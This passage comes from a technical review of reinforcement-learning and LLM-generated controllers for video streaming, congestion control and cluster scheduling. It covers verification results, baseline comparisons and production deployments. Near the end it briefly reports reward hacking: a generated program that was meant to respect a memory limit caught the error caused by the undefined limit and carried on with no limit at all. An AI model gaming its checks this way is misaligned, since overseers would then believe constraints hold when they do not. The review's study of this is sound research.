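It found some violations even in fully trained versions of Pensieve, and some properties that had held earlier in training later failed. Another counterexample came from CMARS, which assigns radio capacity to groups of mobile users. On a nearly idle network, changing the inputs by a thousandth of their range raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29, almost all the available capacity.

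The size of the neural network affected how many questions the verifiers could settle. One version of Pensieve had about a quarter as many weights as another and earned nearly the same reward, but the verifiers left about 45 percent fewer questions about it undecided. An operator who wants proofs should therefore try the smallest neural network that performs well.

Zangooei and colleagues proved that Aurora satisfies all three of their properties when each input is limited to 70 percent of its range, and showed that all three fail over the full range. Because this version of Aurora has nine inputs, the proofs cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, of the possible input combinations.

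### When a proved property is not enough

The two-neuron network satisfies its property but is still a bad controller. When the queue is full but no packets have been lost yet, both neurons output zero, so the controller doesn't slow down. Zangooei and colleagues make the same point with a network that always gives the same output, which passes every comparative test of this kind. Canopy's performance property has the same gap, because a window that never changes satisfies both halves, even if it holds 10 packets on a path with room for 400.

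Experts can also disagree about which property a controller should satisfy. When delay is low and half the packets are lost, whiRL's property requires Aurora to slow down, while Canopy's forbids shrinking the window. Satisfying a property can even guarantee a failure. If a connection moves to a longer route, the extra delay looks like a queue, and a controller that fully satisfied Canopy's property could not enlarge its window on the empty link until its estimate of the minimum delay rose to match the new route.

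Most of these guarantees also cover only one or a few decisions. Eight steps of Pensieve amount to a 36-second video. Canopy's robustness property limits the effect of noise to 1 percent per decision, but 70 such changes in the same direction could double the window.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems*, used induction to extend whiRL to sessions of any length. If the first k steps are good, and any k good steps in a row must lead to another good one, then every step is good. The second condition depends on the rules for what the environment may do next. If these rules allow too much, they produce counterexamples that could never happen. The proof also doesn't cover route changes if the rules leave them out.

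## Does reinforcement learning beat the controllers operators already use?

Most cluster operators still use heuristics. The usual explanation is that learned controllers cope badly with late measurements, changing workloads and other problems in production. In 2026, Khilji and colleagues tested this explanation on three of the most cited learned systems: DeepRM, Decima and the autoscaler from *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019).

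### Nine predictions made in advance

The team exposed each system to three disturbances in simulation:

- Measurements arrived late, by 10 seconds for DeepRM and the autoscaler. Decima's simulator has its own scale for lag, and the team used the top of its realistic range.
- Job lengths had a heavier tail. For DeepRM and the autoscaler, the lengths followed a Pareto distribution instead of an exponential one. With the same mean, about one job in 164 then takes more than ten times the average, compared with one in 22,000. For Decima, the mix of jobs shifted towards the large ones in a production trace.
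- Small errors, chosen to alter the policy's decisions, corrupted its inputs. The heuristic kept the true values.

Khilji and colleagues predicted that, in each of the nine combinations, the learned controller would degrade more than the best heuristic supplied with its code. Before any run with a disturbance, they recorded which heuristic, measure, disturbance size and statistical test they would use, so they could not choose these to suit the results. Each test used 30 pairs of runs, with both controllers facing the same conditions in each pair. Pairing removes much of the chance variation that makes field trials take so long.

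The table shows how much better each learned controller did. For DeepRM, the measure is slowdown, which is a job's completion time divided by its length. For the autoscaler, it is the cost the autoscaler was trained to minimise, and for Decima, it is the average time to finish a job, in the simulator's units.

| Disturbance | DeepRM's lead | Autoscaler's lead | Decima's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | −85.8 | 3.0% |
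| Late measurements | 195.7 | 965.1 | 716,396 |
| Heavy-tailed jobs | 91.8 | −106.0 | 8,044 |
| Corrupted inputs | 23.6 | −91.0 | 2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions were wrong. The two correct ones both concern the autoscaler, which already performed worse than the heuristic in all 30 undisturbed runs.

This does not vindicate learning, partly because of how the team scored the predictions. They counted a prediction as correct only if the learned controller ended up performing worse than the heuristic, so a controller with a large lead could lose more performance than the heuristic and still come out ahead. DeepRM's lead fell from 24.5 without a disturbance to 23.6 with corrupted inputs. Only DeepRM's inputs were corrupted, so any loss was in its own performance, although a difference this small may be due to chance.

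The corrupted inputs did change DeepRM's preferred action in about 70 percent of states. Khilji and colleagues suspected that many of its actions are nearly interchangeable, so they retrained it with 3 visible jobs to choose from instead of 10. The corruption still did no measurable harm to the overall result, so DeepRM's tolerance of corrupted inputs remains unexplained.

Reinforcement learning had its largest leads over the heuristics when measurements arrived late, mostly because the heuristics broke down. The way the team applied outdated decisions left the heuristic compared with DeepRM doing nothing in 68.6 percent of steps. When the team let that heuristic start the first job that fit instead, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63 percent.

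### How a threshold rule collapses

The autoscaler's lead of 965 has a similar cause. The rule it was compared with adds a copy of the service when utilisation is high and removes one when it is low, with nothing to steady it. In an invented example, constant demand would fully occupy 2.5 copies. The rule adds a copy above 60 percent utilisation and removes one below 40 percent, but each measurement is four steps old.

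| Step (invented example) | Copies running | True utilisation | Reported utilisation | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 63% | 63% | Add one |
| 4 | 8 | 31% | 63% | Add one |
| 7 | 9 | 28% | 36% | Remove one |
| 13 | 3 | 83% | 36% | Remove one |
| 16 | 2 | 125% | 63% | Add one |
| 22 | 8 | 31% | 63% | Add one |

The threshold rule swings indefinitely between two and nine copies, although five would have been right throughout. At two copies, demand exceeds capacity and requests pile up. In the simulator, the rule swung between its minimum and maximum number of copies, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity.

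Production autoscalers have protections against this. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the standard autoscaler checks utilisation every 15 seconds by default and calculates the number of copies directly:

new copies = current copies × measured utilisation / target utilisation, rounded up

In an example from Kubernetes (2025), the autoscaler increases a service from 50 copies to 60 when they are running at 90 percent and the target is 75 percent. It ignores deviations of less than 10 percent from the target. When removing copies, it uses the highest recommendation from the past five minutes, so one outdated low reading cannot shrink the service.

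Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent controller, set its target to 50 percent and repeated the autoscaler tests.

| Disturbance | Learned autoscaler's lead over the threshold rule | Its lead over the Kubernetes equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Late measurements | 965.1 | 23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed jobs | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Corrupted inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned autoscaler's lead when measurements were late fell to about a fortieth of its former size, and it lost the other three tests. It lost those three by more to the threshold rule than to the Kubernetes equivalent, so the threshold rule is a weak baseline only when measurements are late. The threshold rule was still competitive with a lag of 2 seconds or less.

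The result did not depend on a single setting. The team tried eight combinations of settings, varying the target utilisation and switching off the five-minute window in four of them. With late measurements, the learned autoscaler beat the Kubernetes equivalent in three of the eight, by at most 62 units. Those were mostly settings with a low target, which makes the Kubernetes equivalent run many spare copies. No setting came near a loss of 965, even without the window. The direct calculation and less frequent checks probably account for much of this, because with 15 seconds between checks, measurements that are 10 seconds old already reflect the previous change.

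### Is Decima's advantage 21 percent or 3 percent?

Mao and colleagues compared Decima with five heuristics on a real cluster of 25 machines running Spark, a widely used data-processing system. The toughest was a weighted fair rule:

job's share of workers = (job's total work)^α / sum of (total work)^α over all jobs

With α at 0, every job gets the same share, and a negative α favours small jobs. The team tried 41 values of α for each experiment and kept the best, usually about −1. This gave the heuristic an advantage, since an operator cannot choose α in hindsight. Decima still cut the average completion time by 21 percent for batches of 20 jobs and by 29 percent for jobs that arrived continuously.

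Outsiders cannot repeat that test with the released code. The repository, *Simulator part of Decima (SIGCOMM '19)*, contains only the simulator, with a notice that the Spark version is being refactored. Its example test compares Decima with a rule called dynamic_partition. Khilji and colleagues used this code to train Decima for the full 10,000 rounds and found it 3.0 percent faster than dynamic_partition.

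The 21 percent is for batches of jobs on a real cluster, whereas the repository's example simulates a stream of arriving jobs. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, tested both workloads in Decima's simulator. Decima finished batches 25 percent sooner than a fair scheduler that splits the workers equally between jobs. The paper's results imply that its lead was only about 3 percent when jobs kept arriving.

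Two independent tests therefore show the small lead for arriving jobs, if dynamic_partition is the same equal-split rule, as its name suggests. Khilji and colleagues, however, describe it as a static split. The small lead is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 cluster test, where equal sharing could not keep up with arriving jobs at a similar load. Without the cluster code, it is difficult to find out whether the simulator overestimates how well equal sharing performs or something on the cluster made it perform worse.

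Khilji and colleagues also compared Decima with a second scheduler, which accounts for dependencies between stages, starts with the job that has the least work left and keeps every worker busy if it can. Decima beat it in the undisturbed test and under all three disturbances. The margins suggest that this scheduler was weaker than dynamic_partition, although Khilji and colleagues consider it stronger. Decima's lead over it was about 410,000 units with heavy-tailed jobs and 150,000 with corrupted inputs, compared with 8,044 and 2,001 over dynamic_partition. Mao and colleagues had found the same weakness in a similar rule in 2019. It put every available worker on the smallest job, even where extra workers barely helped, and did worse than equal sharing.

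*Carbon- and Precedence-Aware Scheduling for Data Processing Clusters* (2025) provides a better independent check, because it ran Decima on real machines as a baseline for schedulers that reduce carbon emissions. On a Kubernetes cluster with 100 Spark workers, Decima's average completion time was 15 percent lower than the default scheduler's. In simulation, Decima and a tuned weighted fair rule performed about the same. Jobs took 65.4 percent as long with Decima, and 65.2 percent as long with the weighted fair rule, as they did when run in order of arrival.

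Decima seems to beat default schedulers, but only the original team's tests have shown it beating a well-tuned rule. That advantage also depends on training Decima for the right workload. In the 2019 tests with a job arriving every 45 seconds on average, the tuned rule took 91.2 seconds per job. Decima took 65.4 seconds after training at that rate, 82.3 after training on a mixture of rates, and 104.8 after training only on jobs 75 seconds apart.

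### Verdicts that changed with the test

Khilji and colleagues repeated the tests with disturbances of different sizes, having committed in advance to report any reversal. Most results held, but when measurements arrived late, the winner depended on the length of the lag, so testing only one lag could have led to either conclusion. At the original lag, Decima won every run by a wide margin. At a quarter of that lag, dynamic_partition beat Decima in 24 of 30 runs, by an average of 13,305 units.

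Oddly, Decima lost at the smaller lag and won at the larger one. The team found no fault in the code that generates the delays. Each lag used a new random set of delays, so the results do not follow a smooth curve, and the reversal may partly be due to which delays were drawn.

The autoscaler's results depended on whether it could keep learning. Khilji and colleagues reproduced the published results to within 0.36 percent when they let it keep learning, as its designers intended. When they froze its policy, its cost without any disturbance rose from 204.1 to 608.9. With late measurements, the learning version beat the threshold rule by 965.1 units, but the frozen version lost to it by 233.7. Testing the learning version is fair to its designers, but an operator who forbids live learning for safety would get the frozen one.

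### How far the results reach

The study covers three systems from 2016 and 2019, two of them from overlapping teams. DeepRM was never tested against a production scheduler, and the Kubernetes equivalent was the team's own version, run in a simulator. The simulators also leave out competition for shared hardware, very short bursts of load and other effects that matter in production.

Khilji and colleagues argue that these omissions do not affect a comparison in which both controllers face the same simulated conditions. This holds for the ranking inside the simulator, but a ranking can change on a real system, as Pensieve's did on Puffer. Their results are strong evidence that the earlier comparisons were unreliable, but much weaker evidence about which controller would perform better in a data centre.

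Weak baselines may also be less of a problem in other fields. Congestion control researchers routinely test against Cubic and BBR, which are already used for real internet traffic. Learned controllers have sometimes performed much worse in those comparisons, as in the Sussex tests.

### Why the evidence is still poor after a decade

Khilji and colleagues blame institutions more than technology. They say journals and reviewers reward gains on benchmarks, so researchers have little reason to look for a stronger baseline. The autoscaler's simulator came with a threshold rule that beats the autoscaler under normal conditions, but Rossi and colleagues published comparisons only with fixed deployments and other learned variants. Khilji and colleagues see the same pattern in newer systems for managing services, and they cite work on recommender systems in which most neural methods lost to properly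 tuned older methods.

These cases show that comparisons are often weak, but not why. The team did not survey reviewers or compare accepted papers with rejected ones. Decima's designers put considerable effort into tuning their baselines and reported a case where Decima lost.

The strongest reply is that a large company can privately test a learned scheduler against its own and adopt it if it does better, whatever reviewers prefer. Hu and colleagues note that even a small improvement in utilisation can save millions of dollars at scale, so a clear advantage should have led to wide use.

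Operators also have technical reasons for caution. According to *MARS* (2026), scheduling heuristics are transparent and stable and need no training, while a learned scheduler is sensitive to the workload and typically needs retraining when its goals change. Hu and colleagues add that engineers struggle to understand or repair a learned policy. They collected ten cases that a copy of Decima handled badly, and the fair scheduler beat Decima on all of them. In one case, the fair scheduler took 16.6 seconds, while Decima took 21.6 both before and after further training on the ten cases. Because of how the cases were chosen, the score doesn't measure how often Decima fails, but the retraining result does show how hard the policy was to repair.

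Some of these obstacles have remedies. Hu and colleagues trained a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate how Decima chooses which stage to run next. They let the fair scheduler set the number of workers. On average, this combination finished batches about 4 percent sooner than Decima, and retraining the tree fixed most of the difficult cases.

The technical reply better explains why operators keep their heuristics. Khilji and colleagues partly concede this when they say that learning has its most credible results in load balancing and simple scaling, where heuristics already work well and the gain rarely justifies the trouble. Their institutional argument is more convincing about the literature, from which operators still cannot learn how much they could gain by switching.

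### What a fair comparison needs

A reinforcement learning controller should be compared with the controller that operators already run, with that controller's protections switched on. For autoscaling, Khilji and colleagues propose the default Kubernetes autoscalers and the methods in Google's Autopilot as baselines. The best heuristic varies with the conditions, so a test needs to include several heuristics.

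The heuristic and the learned controller also need equal tuning, because a heuristic left at its default settings makes the learned controller look better than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving the comparator at least as much care and computing time as the new method, and stating the budget. Researchers should tune both controllers on one set of traces and test them on another, since a heuristic tuned on the test traces makes the learned controller look worse than it is.

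Researchers should draw the workloads from several production traces and test disturbances across a range of sizes fixed in advance. The learned controller should run as it would in service, whether frozen or still learning. Because chance affects training, the test should include several separately trained policies. Khilji and colleagues want researchers to report separate operational measures and negative results, and to release enough code to reproduce the headline figure.

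Simulation makes it easy to test many conditions, but the final comparison has to run on shared physical machines. *Learning to Remember* (2026) takes a step towards this by testing four scaling strategies on two hardware clusters. Its learned policy sets the Kubernetes autoscaler's target utilisation and a limit on incoming requests, while the autoscaler still sets the number of replicas. *Learning to Score* (2026) similarly uses reinforcement learning to tune the weights in an existing job scheduler. Designs like these let researchers measure what learning adds by running the same production controller with learned settings and with carefully tuned fixed ones.

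## What has reached production, and in what form?

Operators' reports describe only a few learned controllers running on real traffic. In most of these controllers, learning supplies a few numbers, a short formula or a choice from a list, and software that engineers already trusted does the rest. *Landscape of Debuggability in Machine Learning for Systems*, a blog post by a researcher who had interned at Google Cloud, describes wide interest in machine learning among large operators but very few systems in production, and names debugging as a main obstacle.

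### Facebook's ABRL: a neural network reduced to three numbers

Facebook's trial of ABRL is one of the largest tests of reinforcement learning on real viewers. Mao and colleagues trained the controller in a simulator on more than 100,000 traces from real viewing sessions, using input-dependent baselines and the reward weights from their automatic search. But the neural network that came out of this training never ran in viewers' browsers. When the team plotted its choices, the bitrate rose almost in a straight line with the forecast bandwidth and with the amount of video in the buffer, so they replaced the network with a formula:

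intended bitrate = a × forecast bandwidth + b × seconds in the buffer + c

To find a, b and c, they picked random combinations of bandwidth and buffer level. For each combination, they averaged a range of evenly spaced bitrates, weighted by the probability the network gave to each bitrate. They then chose the values of a, b and c that best fit these averages overall. The player uses the highest available bitrate below the intended one.

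Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.1 and c is −0.4 (invented figures). With a forecast of 3 megabits per second and 10 seconds in the buffer, the intended bitrate is 1.8 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 2.4, and a player with versions at 1, 2 and 4 megabits per second picks 2. If the forecast halves, the intended bitrate drops to 1.5 and the player picks 1. An engineer can work out the rule's response to any situation by hand, which is impractical with a neural network.

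The team still needed the neural network, because a linear rule trained directly with reinforcement learning did worse than Facebook's existing heuristic. They suspect that even a simple policy is hard for the training algorithm to find when it has so few weights to adjust.

In simulation, translating the learned policy into a formula raised the average stall rate by 0.8 percent and lowered quality by 0.6 percent. Facebook then compared the formula with its existing heuristic for a week, over more than 30 million viewing sessions worldwide. With the formula, the average bitrate was 1.6 percent higher, the stall rate 0.4 percent lower and watch time 0.2 percent longer. The bitrate gain was statistically significant every day, but on some days the stall rate was no better than the heuristic's. Connections below 500 kilobits per second benefited most, with 5.9 percent higher bitrates and 2.4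 percent fewer stalls. The translation increased stalls in simulation by twice as much as the formula reduced them in the live test, so Facebook may have given up a good part of the possible gain to get a rule it could check.

Mao and colleagues do not say whether Facebook kept the formula after the trial. They describe plans to retrain it regularly and to try it on mobile phones, where networks vary more. They concede that, for a simple rule with a fixed form, Bayesian optimisation is currently more practical than reinforcement learning. They think reinforcement learning would become more useful if the controller received inputs the heuristic lacked, such as the viewer's region or the type of video.

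The short-video platform Kuaishou did use Bayesian optimisation. *Towards User-level QoE* describes LingXi, which keeps an existing bitrate algorithm and adjusts its objective for each viewer, because tolerance for stalls varies widely. About a fifth of viewers left after almost any stall, and another fifth put up with more than five seconds. LingXi simulates playback under several settings, uses a neural network to estimate how likely the viewer is to leave after a stall, and picks the setting with the lowest predicted chance of leaving. In a test on 8 percent of Kuaishou's traffic, total stall time fell by 1.3 percent and watch time rose by 0.15 percent. For viewers with less than 2 megabits per second of bandwidth, stall time fell by about 15 percent.

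### Narya: choosing from a short list

Microsoft's Narya decides what to do with a cloud server that is likely to fail. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, by Levy, Yao and colleagues, describes a case from before Narya made these decisions. A prediction model estimated a 70 percent chance that a server would fail, but nobody acted on the warning. The server crashed 31 hours later, and its 17 virtual machines were offline for over an hour.

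Engineers previously used one fixed plan for such servers. They stopped new virtual machines from starting there, tried to move the existing ones without interrupting them, forced out any left after seven days, and sent the server for repair. Narya chooses between this plan and a few others, such as restarting the host software, returning the server to service after the waiting period, or doing nothing. Doing nothing is sometimes right because about one in five warnings is false.

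For some kinds of fault, Narya runs an ordinary randomised trial and then adopts the response with the fewest interruptions. For others it uses a bandit algorithm, which keeps a probability distribution for the number of interruptions each response causes per server. The algorithm draws one value from each distribution and picks the response with the lowest draw. If two responses had each been tried on ten servers, with 30 interruptions under the first and 20 under the second, Narya's formula would lead the algorithm to pick the second about 92 percent of the time and test the first the rest of the time. The algorithm gradually gives old results less weight, because a firmware update can change which response is best.

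Narya had run in Azure for 15 months when Levy and colleagues described it. In March 2020, across nine experiments, it reduced interruptions from the hardware faults it handles by an estimated 26 percent compared with the old plans. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35 percent.

The short list limits the harm from a bad choice, since every response on it is one an engineer might reasonably have chosen. Narya also limits how many servers it can take out of use at once, and it doesn't use the bandit's recommendations until the bandit has a minimum number of results. When Levy and colleagues simulated the bandit on one type of disk fault without these safeguards, it settled almost entirely on one response in 27 percent of runs. In some of those runs, that response was the worst one.

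Narya's slow pace gives people time to notice a mistake but delays learning. The bandit waits 10 to 30 days to count the interruptions that follow a choice, so it could repeat a bad choice for weeks. Microsoft therefore monitors Narya separately, and has had to intervene. Outdated prediction rules flagged many healthy servers in a short time. The measure that Narya minimises left out some harm to customers, so the team began to monitor support tickets as well. The monitoring also caught a change in the format of several operating-system signals, which Narya had not detected.

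### SelfTune: adjusting an existing scheduler

SelfTune, also from Microsoft, sets the configuration parameters of other programs. It tries values close to the current ones, receives a score such as the day's response times, and moves towards values that score well. The program it tunes keeps its own logic, so a bad trial usually leaves a familiar scheduler running with slightly worse settings.

SelfTune's largest reported use is on the servers that hold Exchange Online mailboxes, where a scheduler decides how many background jobs may run at once. According to Microsoft's *Automatic post-deployment management of cloud applications*, SelfTune first ran on more than 3,000 servers for four to five weeks. Throughput rose by at least 20 percent on heavily throttled servers in several groups, with at most mild harm to disk health. Microsoft then extended SelfTune to nearly 200,000 servers. The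 20 percent figure is for the servers with the most to gain, and Microsoft gives no average for the whole fleet. SelfTune's other proposed uses were at an earlier stage. For example, the results for managing virtual machines in Azure Functions came from simulations.

Google's Autopilot, which sets how much processor time and memory a job may use, relies on usage statistics and supervised methods instead. This works because a log of past memory use shows roughly what limit would have been enough, at least if the job never reached its limit. Narya has to try different responses because, once a server has gone for repair, there is no record of what would have happened if it had stayed in service.

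### Decision trees distilled from neural networks

A linear formula works only if the policy is close to linear. Distillation is a more general method that fits a simpler model to the network's choices, as Hu's team did when they trained a decision tree to imitate Decima. Metis distills networking controllers. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) does the same for cluster schedulers and reports that the readable model also helps engineers choose the reward. The paper also cites evidence that trees trained directly by reinforcement learning struggled even with simple control problems, much as ABRL's linear rule did.

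The tree imitates the network's choices but may use different logic to reach them, according to the blog post on debugging. This is a serious problem if engineers use the tree to explain a neural network that stays in service. It matters much less if they deploy the tree itself, because they can then read the rules that produce the decisions. The remaining drawback is that a tree too small to capture the network's policy performs worse than the network.

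NVIDIA distilled its data-centre congestion controller mainly for speed. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) converted the neural network into a set of decision trees with negligible loss of quality. The trees run 500 times faster, fast enough to make decisions within microseconds on a network card. On cards in a live cluster, the converted controller was the only method that performed well on every benchmark. This test was much closer to production than a simulation, but it used benchmarks rather than customer traffic. A large set of trees whose outputs are added together is also hard to read, so the conversion does more to reduce computing time than to make the controller easier to check.

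### Google's scheduling formula

A language model can also write the readable rule directly, without imitating a neural network. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts with a working program and uses language models to propose changes. It scores every new version automatically and includes the best ones in later prompts.

Google used an early version on Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Borg can strand resources, for example when a machine has no memory left for another job but still has idle processor cores. The paper *AlphaEvolve* gives the rule that the search found, which scores every machine that could take a waiting job:

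score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. For example, a job might need 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Machine (invented example) | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
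| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when the job would use equal shares of the free processor capacity and free memory. Machine B scores badly because the job would take half its cores but only an eighth of its memory, which could leave memory stranded. Machine C scores better than A because it has more room.

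The search scored its candidates in a simulator built from past workloads. Google then tested the winner on more recent workloads and deployed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator, and the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in service for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Borg removes unsuitable machines before the formula ranks the rest, so a mistake in the formula could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine unable to run it.

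*AlphaEvolve* says that Google preferred this method to deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The paper gives no figures for the reinforcement learning version, so outsiders cannot tell how large the performance difference was or how much effort Google put into that version.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve for other rules. One divides large matrix multiplications into blocks for Google's AI chips. It made those multiplications 23 percent faster on average and shortened the training of the Gemini models by 1 percent. Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) adds a rule for reorganising stored data in the Spanner database, which cut the extra writing to storage by 20 percent. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares several systems that search for code in this way and finds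 reported production use only for AlphaEvolve.

### How generated rules fail

A language model writes these rules before deployment, so they add almost no overhead at runtime. Using the model as the controller is far slower. *CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, 2026) had a language model set a sender's window directly, waiting at least two seconds between decisions in the initial design. In emulation, this cut delay by up to half with little loss of throughput, but when the sender shared a link with conventional senders, the conventional senders took most of the capacity.

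Rules written in advance can still fit their test conditions too closely. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) generated rules for deciding what to remove from a cache. For each of eight workload traces, a small language model wrote 500 candidates over 20 rounds, using the two best so far as examples for the next round. The eight searches cost a total of about $7 in model fees. Every winner matched or beat 14 established heuristics on the trace used to select it. Results varied on other traces in the same collection, with the best rule beating all 14 heuristics on 64 percent of traces and the worst on 14 percent. On average, a heuristic from 1998 beat every generated rule in both of the trace collections used.

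The same team generated 100 congestion control rules for the Linux kernel. The kernel's automatic safety check accepted 63 at the first attempt and another 19 after the model received the error messages. Code from newer models would probably pass more often. But the check tests only whether code is safe to run, and on one emulated link the accepted rules used from 23 to 98 percent of the capacity.

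Engineers can reduce errors by restricting what the model may write, but this can also remove the benefit. In a test reported in *Vulcan* (2025), tightly restricted cache rules never broke the surrounding system, but the best of those based on LRU, a standard heuristic, reduced cache misses almost exactly as much as LRU itself.

Reward hacking occurs here too. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a generated program that was supposed to respect a memory limit. The limit was undefined, which caused an error, and the program caught the error and continued without a limit. Such exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small edits. The same paper found that rules for renting cheap, interruptible cloud machines did worse on new workloads if the search had used a single pattern of availability. Including varied patterns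 reduced the problem, as it does in reinforcement learning.

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) searches for inputs on which a language model's rule does badly, then shows them to the model and explains why the rule fails. The resulting rules performed about 28 times better in the worst case than those from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, and were also better on average. In *ReForge* (2026), a language model revises a bitrate rule as new networks appear, and each revision has to pass an acceptance test on the networks served so far. In a real browser player with replayed bandwidth, playback stalled for 0.7 seconds per session under the final rules, compared with 1.9 seconds under the heuristic RobustMPC at about the same bitrate. ReForge has not run on a live service.

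### What the deployed systems share

The table separates systems in regular service from trials and prototypes.

| System | Extent of use | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Borg formula | Whole fleet, for over a year by May 2025 | A short formula that ranks suitable machines |
| SelfTune | Nearly 200,000 mail servers | An existing scheduler with learned settings |
| Narya | Azure, for 15 months when described | A choice from a fixed list of responses |
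| Microsoft Teams' bandwidth estimator | In service after a randomised trial | A policy trained offline |
| LingXi | Test on 8% of Kuaishou's traffic | An existing bitrate algorithm with a learned objective |
| ABRL | One-week trial, later use unreported | A linear formula |
| NVIDIA's congestion controller | Benchmarks on a live cluster | Decision trees |
| ReForge and the generated cache rules | Prototypes | Code written by a language model |

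Most of these systems leave the basic operation to older software, which limits the damage a bad decision can do. Their operators also compared them with the existing controller on real traffic or hardware, not just in a simulator. Only Narya and SelfTune keep learning in service, and both work over days or weeks. Most of the systems that make fast decisions use a rule fixed beforehand.

Few of these systems use reinforcement learning in the full sense, where training takes into account how each action affects later ones. Narya and SelfTune use bandit methods, LingXi uses Bayesian optimisation, and the Borg formula came from a search over programs. Only ABRL, the NVIDIA controller and the Teams estimator learned from sequences of decisions, and the Teams estimator is the only one of the three known to be in regular service. It is also the main exception to the preference for readable rules.

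This list probably makes learned controllers look more successful than they are. Companies have more reason to publish an improvement than to report that they switched a controller off. Levy and colleagues are unusual in describing what went wrong with a system in production. Operators may also keep successful controllers secret for commercial reasons, so more could be in use than the published cases suggest, even if the success rate is lower.
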